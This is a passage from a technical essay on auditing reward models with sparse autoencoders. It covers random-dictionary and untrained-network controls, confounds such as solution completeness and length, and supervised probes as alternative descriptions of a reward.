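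Although the bright-event latent had a stable label, the direction head barely depended on it. Removing the latent increased the average error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, about the same as removing unrelated latents. For scale, replacing the whole activation with its average changed the estimate by 56 degrees. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same activations to predict the size of the direction error, and that head did depend on the bright-event latent. So a latent can be real, well labeled and reproducible, but irrelevant to one output and important to another. Likewise, finding a stable "hedging" latent in a reward network doesn't show that the reward depends on hedging.

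The reverse also happened with another latent, which fired more on bright events but failed the test for a brightness label. Removing it raised the direction error by 15 degrees on bright, clean events, and either increasing or decreasing its activation made the estimates worse. This pattern appeared with all four seeds. The effect is a finding about the network, although its cause has no good label.

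One of the four seeds, used alone, would have given the wrong answer about a whole group of latents. With the other three seeds, removing all the latents that responded to clean events had no notable effect on the direction. With this one, removing them changed the direction by about 10 degrees, because the group included a latent that the SAE needed to reconstruct the activation.

### Random dictionaries and untrained networks

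Negative controls show which parts of the test a meaningless dictionary could pass. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained restricted SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version kept its random decoder directions fixed. A second could adjust each decoder direction only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third kept its encoder directions fixed.

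The second version came close to ordinary SAEs on the usual metrics:

| Metric | Directions kept near random | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The directions in this version were only partly random, because with a similarity of 0.8, training could still change up to 36% of a direction's squared length. With fixed decoder directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Learning the directions therefore helped, but an SAE could achieve most of a normal interpretability score without learning much about them.

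An auditor should fit the reward in the same way to dictionaries of fixed random directions. A comparison between seeds should distinguish these from trained dictionaries, because among 73,728 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. If a random dictionary matches the trained ones at any level of the test, the result at that level is no evidence that the trained ones found the network's features. This will probably happen with accuracy, since random directions predicted preferences about as well as latent activations in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

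Korznikov and colleagues also trained four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. Dictionaries that agree in a reward test may therefore be missing the same features.

The other control randomizes the network's weights and trains the SAE as usual. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the latents' explanations and the reconstructions scored about as well as those for the trained models. A network with random weights still passes on some information about its input, so a latent can respond to a particular word even if the network has learned nothing about it. In Gerasimov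 and colleagues' version of this control, retraining exposed most such latents. Heap and colleagues recommend testing randomized networks routinely and measuring how abstract the latents are, since a latent for one word is weaker evidence of learning than a latent for an idea.

To test a fitted reward, the auditor could randomize the layers below the SAE, train a new dictionary, and fit weights to the same preferences. Even in this randomized network, a latent for the word "perhaps" might get a large positive weight and the label "hedging". The label and weight would describe the preference data accurately, but they wouldn't show that the original network had learned to represent hedging.

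### The solution-completeness confound

Even a latent that recurs in every dictionary can track something simpler than its label. For example, Nagilla and colleagues trained an SAE for 500 steps on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning transcripts. The full set of latent activations didn't separate the two groups, with a silhouette score of 0.005. The score rose to 0.79 only after they selected the latents that best distinguished the groups and plotted the same transcripts again. Selecting latents for separation and then measuring separation on the same data makes a high score much easier to get.

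They then looked for simpler explanations. High-reward transcripts had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the others, and more of them reached a final answer. A classifier that used only word and phrase frequencies had an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out transcripts. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random high-reward transcript above a random low-reward one. Length, whether the reasoning section was properly closed, and whether the answer was boxed together gave an AUC of 0.70.

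Completeness clearly contributes to the separation, but the evidence is weaker for the researchers' conclusion that it explains most of it. The figure of 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20, and the word classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and answer-formatting words. The classifiers show that simple cues could have produced the separation, but because none of them used the SAE's latents, they don't show which cue each latent tracks.

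Changing the SAE's training text is more informative than changing its seed, which probably wouldn't reveal the confound because every SAE trained on these transcripts could learn to detect finished solutions. In the general-purpose SAE the researchers used as a control, no latent passed the selection threshold, and the 50 most different latents gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. They note that a fairer control would use reasoning transcripts without selecting them by reward. Their results come from single runs, so they don't show which selected latents would reappear with a new seed.

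Matching is a more direct check. The auditor would compare high-reward and low-reward solutions of similar length that all end in a boxed answer, and see whether the latents still distinguish them. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested their bright-event latent this way on events with similar pulse counts, total light and directions. Its AUC fell from 0.91 to as low as 0.79, so those properties accounted for some, but not all, of the original separation.

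The auditor can also edit the solutions, either by deleting the final line, which makes a solution incomplete but leaves the earlier reasoning intact, or by introducing a mistake in the middle and keeping the ending. If the latent and the score respond only to the deletion, the latent should be labeled "finished solution", however often it recurs across dictionaries.

### Descriptions that don't need a canonical dictionary

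An auditor can also describe a reward without listing latents. The simplest way is to use the reward direction $w$, which doesn't depend on an SAE. However, $w$ is a list of thousands of numbers with no separate entries for hedging or politeness. The auditor can read the responses that score highest along $w$, but a response may score highly for several reasons at once.

Projecting $w$ onto a small subspace that several dictionaries share keeps some of the structure, but it doesn't give separate weights for "hedging" and "apology" unless there is independent evidence for those axes. This description depends less on the dictionary, but still depends on it somewhat, because the auditor has to find the latents that span the subspace. Principal component analysis is a useful additional check. In the neutrino model, the tenth principal component followed nearly the same combination of brightness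 and cleanliness as the SAE latents, although it merged what the SAE had separated.

A supervised probe, like the one in the first-letter test, starts with labeled examples of a concept instead. For a linear probe with unit-length direction $q$, moving the activation one unit along $q$ changes the reward by $w^{\top}q$. A probe can also use information that no single latent contains. In the neutrino model, a linear probe identified events with large direction errors (AUC 0.925), although no single latent passed the tests for that property.

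Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to build a reward from the start. Their "features" are the outputs of supervised probes, not SAE latents. They asked Gemma 3 12B questions that called for long factual answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web search. They trained two probes to find claims and predict which were false. They trained two more to judge whether the model had properly withdrawn or corrected a false claim, and used their outputs as rewards for further training. The probes read the original model's activations, so training couldn't raise the reward by changing the representation they read.

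The resulting system hallucinated 58% less often than the original model, and each reward cost about a ninetieth as much as asking the grader. Most of the reduction came from using the monitoring system while the model was answering. Prasad and colleagues attributed 35 of the 58 points to inserting corrections into the text, which improved what the model wrote next, 13 to the corrections themselves, and 10 to a drop in the model's own tendency to hallucinate. The probes were useful as a training signal, but this doesn't show that an auditor could use similar probes to describe an unknown reward.

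Their reward is easier to describe than a list of 65,536 weights, because the researchers chose what each probe should measure. That description is incomplete, though, because they multiplied the probe's output by a language model's ratings of whether the answer was readable and on topic. Their probes also combine information from many tokens, so they don't provide a single direction $q$ to compare with a reward head.

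Probes have a uniqueness problem too, but it comes from the labeled data. If most of the hedged examples also contain an apology, the probe can mix the two, and $w^{\top}q$ will include some of the reward for apologizing. A different set of labels could give a different value. The auditor can reduce this risk by using pairs of responses that differ only in hedging, and can check for the problem by training new probes on other examples.

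| Description | What it depends on | What it gives up in readability |
|---|---|---|
| Reward direction | The reward network | It has no named parts. |
| Subspace | The network and the method of grouping directions | It names a topic but doesn't divide it into separate causes. |
| Supervised probe | The network, the labels and the examples | It covers only concepts the auditor chose in advance. |

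An SAE can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label. An auditor studying good reasoning might not think to train a probe for boxed answers until they notice a latent that fires on them. They could then train one and check whether removing the box changes the network's score.
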